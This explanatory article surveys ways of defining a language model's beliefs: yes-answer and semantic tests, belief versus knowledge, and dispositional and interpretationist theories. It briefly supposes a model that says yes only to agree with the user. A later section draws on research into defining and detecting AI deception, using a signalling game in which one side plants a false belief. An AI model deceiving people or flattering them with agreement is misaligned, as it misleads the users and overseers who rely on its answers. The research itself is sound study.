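# How to define what a language model believes, by yes answers, paraphrase and implication

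## What does it mean to define a model's belief by a test?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots and question-answering systems run on such models, and people who study them often say that a model believes something, for example that eagles are birds or that a magnet will pick up a penny. But "believes" may not have a settled meaning when applied to a program, so researchers who want to count, compare or correct a model's beliefs need a rule for deciding which beliefs it has. Under the simplest rule, the yes-answer test, a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. Stricter rules, known as semantic tests, also take into account how the model answers rewordings of the statement and questions about what follows from it.

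### From a prompt to a yes and a number

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the text that a user supplies), it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To get a yes or a no, a researcher enters a question such as "Is a swallow a bird?" and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. If "yes" gets 0.6, "no" gets 0.2 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.2, the answer is yes. The confidence in that answer, a number between 0 and 1, could be the raw 0.6, or it could be 0.75 if the researcher divides 0.6 by the sum of the "yes" and "no" probabilities.

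Such choices can change the number a great deal. Tafjord and Clark (2021), in *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw*, describe a model that can score any list of candidate answers. The software forces Macaw to produce each candidate and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. When the question was which animal is the largest in the world, "whale" scored 0.007, "elephant" 0.005 and "mouse" almost zero. The scores are far below one because the model could also have written "blue whale" or something else. When the question listed the three animals as options, the score of "whale" rose to 0.999. Whale ranked above elephant both times, but if the score measured strength of belief, Macaw would have gone from strong doubt to near certainty that the whale is the largest.

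In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) trained a model to judge statements by producing the word "true" or "false". They turned the probability of that word into a score and counted a statement as believed if it scored above 0.5. "A paperclip is made of steel" scored 0.995, but a statement that scored 0.51 would also have counted as a belief.

### Statements, propositions and what a test measures

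"A swallow is a bird" is a statement, a sentence that can be true or false. "Swallows are birds" and the German "Die Schwalbe ist ein Vogel" are different statements, but all three say the same thing, which is called a proposition. Philosophers commonly treat propositions as the objects of belief, so a German speaker and an English speaker can share a belief about swallows even though they express it in different sentences. A language model receives only particular sentences, so its answer to one question is evidence about one wording, and the tester has to infer how the model would answer other wordings.

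The yes-answer test is an operational definition, which means it defines a concept by a procedure for measuring it. Air temperature could similarly be defined as whatever a thermometer shows. Such definitions let two laboratories use a word in the same way without first agreeing on a theory, which is useful for belief because the theories disagree. But a procedure can respond to more than the thing people wanted to measure. A thermometer in direct sunlight, for example, shows a figure well above the air temperature. If that figure were the temperature by definition, knowing the temperature would no longer help people decide whether to wear a coat.

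The result of testing a language model can depend on how the question is laid out. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters and the model had only to pick a letter. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved calibration further, but replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both calibration and accuracy markedly worse. They also warn against leaving the options out, because the model then divides its probability among different statements of the same proposition,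 such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

Good calibration would not show that a model's confidence is the strength of its belief either. Calibration compares confidence with the facts, whereas the strength of a belief is how firmly the believer holds it, and a person can be quite sure of something false. Kadavath and colleagues describe the probability that an answer is true as the model's response to a question about the world, and they trained a separate measure of whether the model itself can answer a given question. They did not intend either measure to define belief, so using one that way requires a further argument.

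### The passage of 2023

The fullest short statement of the yes-answer test comes from Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*. They built a layer of software that looks for contradictions among a model's answers and repairs them, so they had to say what it was that contradicted what. Their paragraph on beliefs makes four moves in three sentences:

- They call the model's factual opinions beliefs and not knowledge, because the opinions may be wrong.
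- They say what believing is in general. An agent believes p, where p stands for any statement, if it "acts as if p was true". They credit this to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's encyclopedia article on belief.
- For their own work they adopt what they call a simple, syntactic version, on which the agent answers "yes" to the question "p?".
- They note that "more semantic versions" are possible, on which the agent also answers "yes" to paraphrases and implications of p.

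Their opening example shows why they avoid the word "knowledge". When asked separately whether giraffes and spiders give live birth, the model answered yes to both, with higher confidence for spiders. By the yes-answer test, it believes both statements, including the false one about spiders.

In the study of language, syntax concerns the form of expressions and semantics their meaning. The yes-answer test is syntactic because it uses only a single string of words and the model's reply to it. If the model says yes to "Is a swallow a bird?" and no to "Are swallows birds?", the test counts the first sentence as a belief and the second as not, without detecting the mismatch that a semantic test would detect. Calling the test syntactic doesn't imply anything about how the model arrives at its reply, which may well depend on what the sentence means.

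Replacing "acts as if p was true" with "answers yes" narrows the definition sharply. The choice is not arbitrary, because answering a question is at least a kind of action for a program that produces only text. But the same program also writes explanations, answers other questions to which p is relevant, and picks between options where p would make a difference. Time is one likely reason for relying on a single answer. The repair system built a network of several hundred nodes for each exam question, and each call to the model took about two seconds. Testing five rewordings of every statement would have made the questioning take several times as long.

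For each statement, the system stored the sentence, a label (true or false) and a confidence in that label. Kassner and colleagues computed this confidence from the model's raw score, *c*. Because the raw scores clustered near 0 and 1, they used the formula e^(*k*(*c* − 1)), with *k* set to 9 after tuning on a separate set of questions. A raw score of 0.995 becomes about 0.96, 0.9 becomes 0.41, and 0.5 becomes 0.01. This adjustment was reasonable because the aim was to weigh answers against one another when they clashed. But the stored number expresses how heavily to penalize overturning an answer, in a system tuned to work well, and should not be read as a direct measurement of how strongly the model believes something.

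### Which came first

The 2023 paragraph adopts the yes answer and mentions the semantic versions as an alternative, but the semantic idea came first. It appears in the earliest version of this work, an April 2021 draft that Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues have since marked as obsolete. That draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory*, asks what it means to believe that eagles are birds. It answers that a system can be said to believe something, or to appear to, if it acts as if it were true. In particular, Kassner and colleagues expect a question-answering system with this belief to give the same answer to "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?", and to answer correctly about implications, such as that eagles lay eggs and have feathers. They allow for lapses, because implications have exceptions and systems reason imperfectly, and they add in a footnote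 that people do not always live up to their professed beliefs either. An outside observer will therefore find *degrees* to which a system acts as if it believes something.

The degree to which a model acts as a believer differs from its confidence. A model might say yes to "Are eagles birds?" with a probability of 0.99 but get half the implications wrong, so it would act as a believer only to a middling degree. Yet in the draft's experiments, the researchers let the model choose between "yes" and "no" and recorded its confidence in the answer as the weight of the belief. In one of their two repair methods, they asked the model questions again with some of its other answers as context, but they did not try paraphrases of the questions.

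The published version of *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, November 2021) says that a system believes a proposition p if it "produces answers consistent with p" and with its other beliefs. This replaces the earlier wording about acting as if something were true. The new wording is more exact for a program that only answers questions, but it drops the link to action in general. The passage keeps the eagle example, the paraphrases and the implications. It omits the earlier remark about degrees, and it now requires correct answers about implications only "conditional on" the system's other knowledge and reasoning abilities.

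The word "correct" is awkward in both 2021 versions when the belief is false. If a model believes that a swallow is a fish and really acts on that belief, it should say that swallows have gills, which is incorrect. The later wording, under which a believer says "yes" to the implications of p, handles this case better because it requires the answers to fit the belief, whether or not they are true.

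The *BeliefBank* experiments again recorded a yes or no answer with a confidence. A typical entry consists of the sentence "a poodle is a dog", the label true and the weight 0.9. The researchers also scored how well the answers as a whole followed 2,612 rules, for example that a dog has a tail or that nothing is both a dog and a bird. A model that broke a rule got a lower consistency score but was still credited with the individual beliefs. Paraphrases did not affect this score, since the rules covered only implications and mutually exclusive categories. The paper opens with a semantic account of belief, but it credits individual beliefs by the yes answer.

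The working procedure became a stated definition in 2022, when Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark wrote in a footnote to *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* that a model believes X if it answers "yes" to the question "Is X true?" They added that other definitions could also be used. Their system wrote short proofs for its answers, tested every premise by querying itself with this question, and discarded any proof with a premise that failed. In *Entailer*, Tafjord and colleagues call the same rule a "simple operational definition". *Entailer* also contains the whole paragraph on beliefs, with its four moves, in almost the same words that the 2023 paper used a year later. The one notable change is that the 2023 paper cites a second source for the yes answer, in addition to the 2021 work cited in *Entailer*.

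That second source, *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs* (Richardson, Tamari and colleagues, 2022), defines a belief as the attribution of a truth value to a proposition relative to a context, and does not contain the yes-answer test. The researchers worked with short stories that they had marked at intermediate points. In one, John moves to the kitchen, picks up an apple and gives it to Mary, so "John has the apple" should be false, then true, then false again. To find out what the model believed at each point, they trained a classifier on its internal representations of the story and the proposition, rather than asking it questions. The classifier sorted each proposition into true, false or unknown. The yes-answer test cannot record "unknown", because the model has to choose between "yes" and "no".

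The 2023 paper shares with this work the general idea that a belief is a truth value attached to a sentence, and Richardson and colleagues describe their definition as similar in spirit to that of *BeliefBank*. But the paper only loosely supports the yes-answer test it is cited for. Richardson and colleagues also acknowledge that their "beliefs" differ from beliefs in important ways, because it is unclear how the information that the classifier picks up affects what the model goes on to write. They say a model may produce an answer that contradicts the belief their method has just assigned to it. The classifier and the yes-answer test would then give opposite results for the same model and sentence, and an operational definition gives no way to decide which is right.

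## Why speak of a model's beliefs rather than its knowledge?

People can believe false things, but they cannot know them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) points out that nobody knows that eighty-four is a prime number, because it isn't one. Philosophers call "know", unlike "believe", a factive verb, which means that if someone knows p, then p is true. When the model that Kassner and colleagues questioned said that spiders give live birth, it could have believed this but could not have known it, however high its confidence.

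The philosopher Allan Hazlett does not accept that "know" is factive. He notes that after a team comes back to win in the final seconds, someone may say that the spectators "knew" it would lose. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) regard such remarks as exaggeration.

Before reporting that a model knows p, a tester must find out whether p is true. The yes-answer test for belief needs only the model's answer, so it can also cover questions nobody has settled yet, such as who will win next year's election.

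Asking a model to apply the words "believe" and "know" itself may not work well. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen models of the time on questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes, and the models gave it 92.1% of the time when p was true but only 54.4% of the time when p was false. They did better, at 80.7%, when the belief belonged to a third person such as James or Mary. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), a follow-up that tries 18 different verbs, reports that the model checks the claim itself and lets the result override the stated belief. These experiments concern the user's beliefs, not the model's own, but they suggest that a tester who asks "Do you believe that p?" could get an answer to "Is p true?", which the yes-answer test asks directly.

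### What knowledge adds to true belief

The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. The justification requirement excludes lucky guesses. If William is sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he did not know it. The model's true answer about giraffes raises a similar doubt, because its false answer about spiders suggests that its grounds for the giraffe answer may have been poor.

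In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that justified true belief might not be enough for knowledge. He described two cases in which someone infers a true belief from a false one that they had good reason to hold. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives a similar, later case. James sees what looks like a dog in a field and concludes that there is a dog there. He is looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, but a real dog is hidden nearby in the same field. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, yet it seems wrong to say that he knows. Most epistemologists still think that knowledge requires justification, truth and belief, but no account of what else it requires has won general acceptance.

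"Know" may also have a weaker everyday sense that requires only true belief. If a teacher asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer could be the number who say "Vienna". Much of the research on knowledge in language models uses something like this sense. Researchers give a model an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and count the fact as known if the model supplies the right word.

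### Two reasons for choosing "belief"

Kassner and colleagues speak of a model's beliefs rather than its knowledge because its opinions may be wrong. This reason would not apply to a model that answered every question correctly.

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) want to study beliefs "of" language models rather than knowledge "in" them. A model may contain much knowledge "to us", in the sense that we can learn from what it writes, but that does not make the model a knower. If knowledge is justified true belief, they argue, it is harder to say that a model knows something than that it believes it.

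The choice between "belief" and "knowledge" matters when a model's answers are false. Someone who uses the model as a reference work would want to throw out "spiders give live birth", but someone who studies the model would keep it, because it may help predict what the model will say about spiders and eggs. Hase and colleagues also wanted to change models so that their wrong answers became right. It makes sense to call this correcting a false belief, but not correcting false knowledge, because knowledge is true by definition.

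### Five definitions of knowledge for a language model

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and works out what each could mean for a language model. It starts with belief. In the basic sense, a model believes p if it assigns p high confidence relative to the alternatives. In a stronger sense, called belief+, the model must also believe everything that follows from p and nothing that implies p is false.

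| Definition | The model knows p if | What a tester must check | Built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true and the model has belief+ in p | Confidence in p, in what follows from p, and in statements that would rule p out | Belief and consistency |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and its grounds are at least partly interpretable | Confidence in p, and either training text that states p or sound reasoning that leads to p | Belief |
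| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Whether such a store exists and contains p | Neither |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness led it to do so | Confidence in p, and how the model arrived at it | Belief |
| Predictive accuracy | The model probably knows p, and relevant statements that follow from p, in the true-belief sense | The same as for true belief, but only for relevant implications and with room for exceptions | Belief and a looser consistency |

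The same model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also said that platypuses have fur, which is consistent with their being mammals. But it said that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Those two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model failed the true-belief definition. It met the predictive one, because most mammals do not lay eggs.

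Failing the model for this answer seems harsh. People accept "Mammals don't lay eggs" as a generalization while knowing about the exceptions, and a zoologist allowed only a yes or a no might well have answered as the model did. The answer counts as a failure only if the sentence is read as a claim about every mammal. Fierro and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and note that a real test would need a large sample of implications. No sample could cover them all, because any statement has endlessly many.

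By the justified-true-belief definition, the model did know that platypuses are mammals. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed the features of mammals, matched them to the platypus and mentioned the exceptions. Fierro and colleagues add that a tester has to verify the reasoning steps. Kassner and colleagues warn that a model can write a compelling explanation with no guarantee that the text expresses what the model has stored. Even if the steps are verified, then, the explanation could have nothing to do with why the model said yes.

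The remaining two definitions are harder to apply. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing for intellectual virtue by tracing an answer to its training text and then examining the model's internal states to see whether it distinguishes reliable from unreliable text, but they regard the choice of test as an open question. The "knowledge bank" in the basic definition could be a separate component of the model, though they knew of nobody who had found one. If the term just means whatever the model outputs, knowledge and belief become the same thing. They note that Kassner and colleagues come close to this by using "model beliefs" and "internal knowledge" interchangeably, despite explaining in the same paper why they prefer the first term.

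Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers: 62% agreed with it, as did 57% of computer scientists. Justified true belief had the support of 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 11% of philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. The survey dates from 2024, and opinions about what current models know may have changed since. It is also a poor measure of support for the true-belief definition, because its wording left out the consistency requirement.

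Four of the five definitions of knowledge include belief, so a tester trying to establish knowledge would nearly always have to establish belief first. Researchers can study a model's beliefs without settling what knowledge is. But the yes-answer test comes closest to belief in the basic sense. Belief+ is far more demanding, and Fierro and colleagues say that even the repair system of Kassner and colleagues only approximates it.

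### Can belief be inferred from knowledge?

One could also argue in the opposite direction, from knowledge to belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes and rejects this argument. Large language models reliably give the right answer when asked for the capital of France, so it is natural to say that they know it is Paris. Knowing something means believing it, so, according to the argument, language models have beliefs.

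A few philosophers have denied that knowing something implies believing it. Colin Radford imagined a man, Albert, who correctly answers in a quiz on English history that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he also gets most of the other questions right, so he has evidently learned the dates and remembered them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Most philosophers disagree, and Hofweber and colleagues also hold that knowing implies believing.

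They object to the claim that the model knows. People can learn about the world from a dictionary, or use tracks in the snow to find out which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Reliable answers show that a model carries information, but something can carry information without having beliefs. This is close to the distinction that Hase and colleagues drew between knowledge "in" a model and beliefs "of" it (Hase is an author of both papers). It is also a problem for the yes-answer test, because a "yes" could equally come from stored information that is not a belief.

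Hofweber and colleagues argue that stored information counts as belief only if its standard of correctness is truth. A false belief that one is the head chef of a French restaurant is defective, but imagining the same thing is not defective just because it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text have a different standard. They are correct whenever they help to predict the next word, even if they misrepresent the world, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models do not generally have beliefs. But developers usually train a chatbot further, for example by rewarding the answers that people rate highly. If the ratings reward truthfulness, truth may become part of the function of the internal states, and the model "might well have beliefs". Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters can reward only what they themselves take to be true.

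If this is right, answers alone cannot settle whether a model believes something. A model could give the answer that a swallow is a bird both before and after the extra training, but believe it only after. Hofweber and colleagues propose using the probabilities of answers like "yes" and "no" to measure how strongly a model believes something, but their method also assumes that the model has beliefs.

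### Does "belief" claim too much?

"Belief" seems more cautious than "knowledge" because it does not imply truth, but it may assume more about the model's mind. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, accepts that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. But an encyclopedia does not literally know or believe anything, and in his view neither does a language model on its own.

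Shanahan's argument starts from how a language model completes sentences. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it continues with "Neil Armstrong", and given "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it continues with "the Shire". The first answer is a fact about the world and the second comes from a novel, but the model produces both in the same way, by calculating which words are likely to come next. For Shanahan, a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world, and a simple question-answering program cannot gather that evidence.

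Shanahan disagrees with Hofweber and colleagues about the effect of further training. He thinks that it changes little, because the model still predicts likely words, now ones that the raters would approve of. Hofweber and colleagues think that rewarding truthfulness can change the function of the model's internal states. More answers from the model would not resolve the disagreement, which is about what gives a state its function.

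In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies that he meant to rule out beliefs in machines. He is concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks there is less need for caution as systems gain abilities such as processing images, retrieving web pages, running code and controlling a robot. Many chatbots can now do the first three, so his objection is weaker for them than for the text-only program he described in 2022.

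Hase and colleagues reply that the word "belief" is useful for prediction. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says that one could call a raccoon's internal state a "registration" or a "data-structure" instead of a belief, but that people would still use the ordinary logic of belief to work out what the animal will do. Shanahan agrees that such talk can be harmless, as when someone says that their phone thinks they are in the car park, because nobody takes it seriously enough to be misled. He fears that people will take it seriously when it is about language models, and successful predictions do not remove that risk.

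Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether attributing a degree of belief to a model helps an observer predict its other answers and decisions. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the model believes anything. If "belief" is only a tool for prediction, that denial doesn't undermine its use. But the word is then justified only if it helps predict further answers or choices, so a single "yes" is not enough to justify it.

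## What does acting as if a statement were true require?

Kassner and colleagues took the formula "acts as if p was true" from Eric Schwitzgebel's survey of theories of belief, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Belief* (2006). Something close to the formula appears there in his description of one theory, traditional dispositionalism, and it is not his own view. He revised the article in November 2023, so the wording may have been different when they cited it. Traditional dispositionalists think that believing something consists in having certain dispositions, which are standing tendencies to act or react in a particular way when the occasion arises. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry.

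Schwitzgebel gives examples of what someone who believes P tends to do: agree when another person states P, show surprise if P turns out to be false, accept Q when shown that P implies Q, and rely on P when carrying out plans. He adds that all of these may count as "being disposed to act as though P is the case". Philosophers normally accept that such behaviour is good evidence of belief. Dispositionalists go further and say that the disposition to behave this way is the belief.

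The yes-answer test uses only the tendency to agree, and the semantic versions add the tendency to accept implications. But Schwitzgebel attaches conditions to agreement that the yes-answer test lacks. The believer must understand the language, want to reveal her true opinion and be physically able to reply.

### Goals and other beliefs

Suppose Maria believes it is raining. If she wants to stay dry and thinks an umbrella will keep the water off, she will take one. If she enjoys walking in the rain, she will leave it at home, and if she thinks the umbrella is broken, she may put on a coat instead. Her belief about the rain is the same each time, so there is no single way to act as if it were raining. This was a serious objection for philosophers who hoped to explain belief entirely by outward behaviour, because their explanation had to mention desires and other beliefs, which they also wanted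 to explain by behaviour. Schwitzgebel traces the objection back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957.

Inferring the belief from the action is equally hard. If Maria leaves the umbrella behind, she may think it is dry outside, or she may not mind getting wet.

Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes, adds desires and other beliefs to the short formula. For Stalnaker, Maria believes P if she tends to do what would get her what she wants if P and all her other beliefs were true. Taking an umbrella would keep her dry if it were raining and the umbrella worked. This holds even if the drops on her window came from a garden sprinkler, so the definition also covers false beliefs. Stalnaker similarly defines desire as a tendency to do what would bring something about if one's beliefs were true. Since each definition relies on the other,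 an observer has to work out beliefs and desires together, from a whole pattern of behaviour.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count speech as behaviour, so a language model's answer can be part of the pattern. But by Stalnaker's definition, a "yes" is a sign of belief only if answering truthfully serves the model's goals, or whatever it has in place of goals. A model that aimed only to agree with the user would say yes regardless of what it believed.

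### Behaviour, thought and experience

Some beliefs hardly affect behaviour. Schwitzgebel mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges are wrong, and an American who never travels but believes there is a church in Nice. Most contemporary philosophers who sympathize with dispositionalism have given up its traditional form. Some, including Schwitzgebel, now count private thoughts and feelings as well as outward behaviour, and no longer try to define belief without mentioning other mental states.

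Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes three kinds of disposition, using the example of Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge:

- Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to say and do things. Joe will say that there is beer in the fridge, and he will go there when he wants one.
- Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, for example by drawing conclusions. Joe is ready to infer that there is beer in the house.
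- Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences. Joe would feel surprised if he opened the fridge and found no beer.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for believing a statement. The more of these dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that he believes it. For people in between, such as those who are gradually forgetting something, neither "he believes it" nor "he doesn't" is quite right.

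Someone can fail to act on a belief and still hold it, if there is an excuse. If Joe is too stingy to admit to a thirsty guest that he has beer, he still believes it is there, because he would act like any other believer once the guest had left. If he denies having beer without such a reason, he probably doesn't realize it is there. A lapse seems to be excusable if it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances, though Schwitzgebel doubts that this can be made into a precise rule. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot whose developers have trained it to decline medical questions. Its refusal to confirm that aspirin thins the blood would be only weak evidence that it lacks the belief if it relied on that fact in other conversations.

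### Superficialism and belief with an asterisk

In a later paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel applies his theory to language models. Superficialism is the view that what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as how they tend to act, and not on the underlying mechanisms. He compares belief to personality. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but anyone with the same tendencies would be just as much an extravert, whatever kind of brain they had.

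Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface, so he thinks that a system without any could be at best an in-between case of a believer. He expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether machines are conscious. In the meantime he proposes the term "belief*", with an asterisk, for a concept that leaves consciousness out. A language model might believe* P if it meets conditions like these:

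- When asked directly about P, it consistently replies with P or something similar.
- It often brings up P where P is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies P, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it.
- If P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to the text it is producing, it commonly states Q or becomes readier to do so.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless new evidence against P comes in.

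A single yes answer meets only part of the first condition. The conditions about rewordings and implications resemble the semantic tests. The last condition requires stability, which Kassner and colleagues do not mention in their definition. Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves words such as "often" and "commonly" vague. In his view, whether a model is close enough to believing* something depends on why the person wants to know.

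Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 did not generally meet these conditions. In March of that year he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order, and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. A tester could have credited it with a false belief by recording only the first sentence, or a true one by recording only the last. Schwitzgebel concluded that it probably had no belief* on the matter. He found models much steadier on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models may be steady on many more facts, so his examples may not reflect what models believe* now.

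### Belief as a tool for prediction

Daniel Dennett also looks to behaviour, but he focuses on what an observer can predict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, he distinguishes three methods of prediction. An observer taking the "physical stance" uses the laws of nature, for example to predict a diver's path to the water. An observer taking the "design stance" assumes that a thing will work as it should, for example that a jogger's heart will beat faster on a hill. An observer taking the "intentional stance" attributes beliefs and desires to a system and predicts that it will act rationally on them.

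For Dennett, a system believes P if attributing that belief helps to capture a pattern in its behaviour that explanations based on its physics or design would miss or make very complicated. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, buys provisions and makes some phone calls. Nobody could work out from physics what these actions have in common, but they make sense together if she believes that a hurricane may be coming. Dennett accepts that under this theory, called interpretationism, a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would have beliefs. He also accepts that two incompatible interpretations may fit a system's behaviour equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which beliefs it has.

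It is less clear how simple a system can be and still have beliefs. Hase and colleagues cite Dennett as arguing that even thermostats have them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that interpretationists like Dennett attribute beliefs to a system only if doing so explains it better than its physics or design does. This seems to exclude a thermostat, since we can predict what it will do just by knowing that it turns on the heating below a set temperature.

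Hase and colleagues study language models using criteria for belief that the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak proposed in 2020. Newen and Starzak define a belief as a state that carries information and is separate from any motivation. Maria, for example, can use her belief that it is raining to decide whether to take an umbrella and whether to water the garden. Schwitzgebel describes certain marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down to water with less oxygen. The magnets carry information about direction, but a bacterium, unlike Maria, cannot use its information for any other purpose.

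By these criteria, a belief should be able to combine with various motives and with other information, and it should have at least some internal structure. The believer should respond to new information, sort new beliefs into categories and be somewhat logically consistent. All these properties come in degrees. Hase and colleagues argue that a strict standard would exclude many beliefs that people sincerely express.

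Their measurements cover rewordings, implications and the effects of changing one of a model's answers. None tests whether the model can combine the same information with different motives, although this is the criterion closest to Stalnaker's idea of acting on a belief.

### A formal definition

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues put goals and actions at the centre of their definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They wanted to define deception, which involves causing a false belief, for artificial agents as well as people. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) groups their account with dispositionalist theories. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an agent believes a proposition φ if two conditions hold:

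1. It acts as though it had observed that φ is true.
2. It would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

Let *a* be what the agent does, *a*(true) what it would do after observing that φ is true, and *a*(false) what it would do after observing that φ is false. The agent believes φ if *a* = *a*(true) and *a* ≠ *a*(false). Believing the opposite would require *a* = *a*(false), so the agent cannot believe both in the same decision. The yes-answer test allows this, because a model can say yes to both a statement and its negation. Kassner and colleagues had to add rules penalizing such pairs to their repair system.

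Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. One player, the signaller, is strong with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller chooses to defend or retreat. The other player, the target, sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise 0. The signaller scores 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

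Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller scores 2 if it defends but only 1 if it retreats, because the target then attacks, so it defends. A strong signaller also defends, since this earns it the full 3. Seeing a defence therefore tells the target nothing new, and the probability that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9. The target earns 0.9 on average by leaving the signaller alone and 0.1 by attacking, so it does not attack. Neither player could do better by changing only its own plan.

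Suppose the signaller is weak. The target leaves it alone, as it would have if it had observed that the signaller was strong. If the target had observed that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. Both conditions hold, so we can conclude, without asking the target anything, that it falsely believes the signaller is strong.

The signaller is a harder case because it has observed its own type but defends whether it is strong or weak. It therefore fails the second condition and is not credited with a belief about its type. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) says that in such cases an agent's behaviour does not reveal what it believes. The American's belief about the church in Nice raises the same problem, because it makes no difference to anything she does.

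The definition also ignores uncertainty. The target would leave the signaller alone at any probability above 0.5 that the signaller is strong, so 0.51 and 0.99 would count equally as belief. When one error is much worse than the other, the definition can even attribute a belief in something the person thinks is unlikely. Suppose that Maria has not looked outside and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is raining. She rates the harm of carrying an umbrella at 1 and of getting soaked at 20. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than 1, so she takes it. She would also take it if she saw rain and would leave it if she saw a clear sky. By the two conditions, she believes that it is raining, even though she thinks it probably isn't.

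Varying the stakes would show her degree of belief more precisely. If getting soaked cost her only 5, the expected cost would be 0.5 and she would leave the umbrella behind. An observer who knew what she cared about could infer from this choice that she puts the chance of rain below 1/5, and from her taking the umbrella when the cost is 20 that she puts it above 1/20.

Starace and colleagues suggest testing algorithms by changing their inputs and watching whether their behaviour changes. A tester could tell a language model in its prompt that it is raining, then that it is dry, and compare its choices with those it makes when told nothing. But reading a claim in a prompt is not quite like observing a fact. A model might ignore or doubt the claim, and then the comparison would not show what the definition requires.

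### Does belief need something inside?

Many philosophers would object that all these theories mistake the signs of belief for belief itself. According to Schwitzgebel, most contemporary philosophers of mind broadly accept representationalism, the view that believing P typically involves having something in one's mind that represents P. In his example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and, several days later, mentions this to their daughter while watching a video about molluscs. Presumably Kai stored the fact and retrieved it, and this caused the remark. Jerry Fodor proposed that people store sentences in an inner "language of thought". To count as a belief, a stored sentence must also be available for drawing conclusions and choosing what to do.

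If representationalists are right, a model without the right kind of internal state could give all the expected answers about swallows and still believe nothing about them. Hofweber and colleagues treat whether a model's internal states represent the world as a separate question, and they assume for their argument that these states do.

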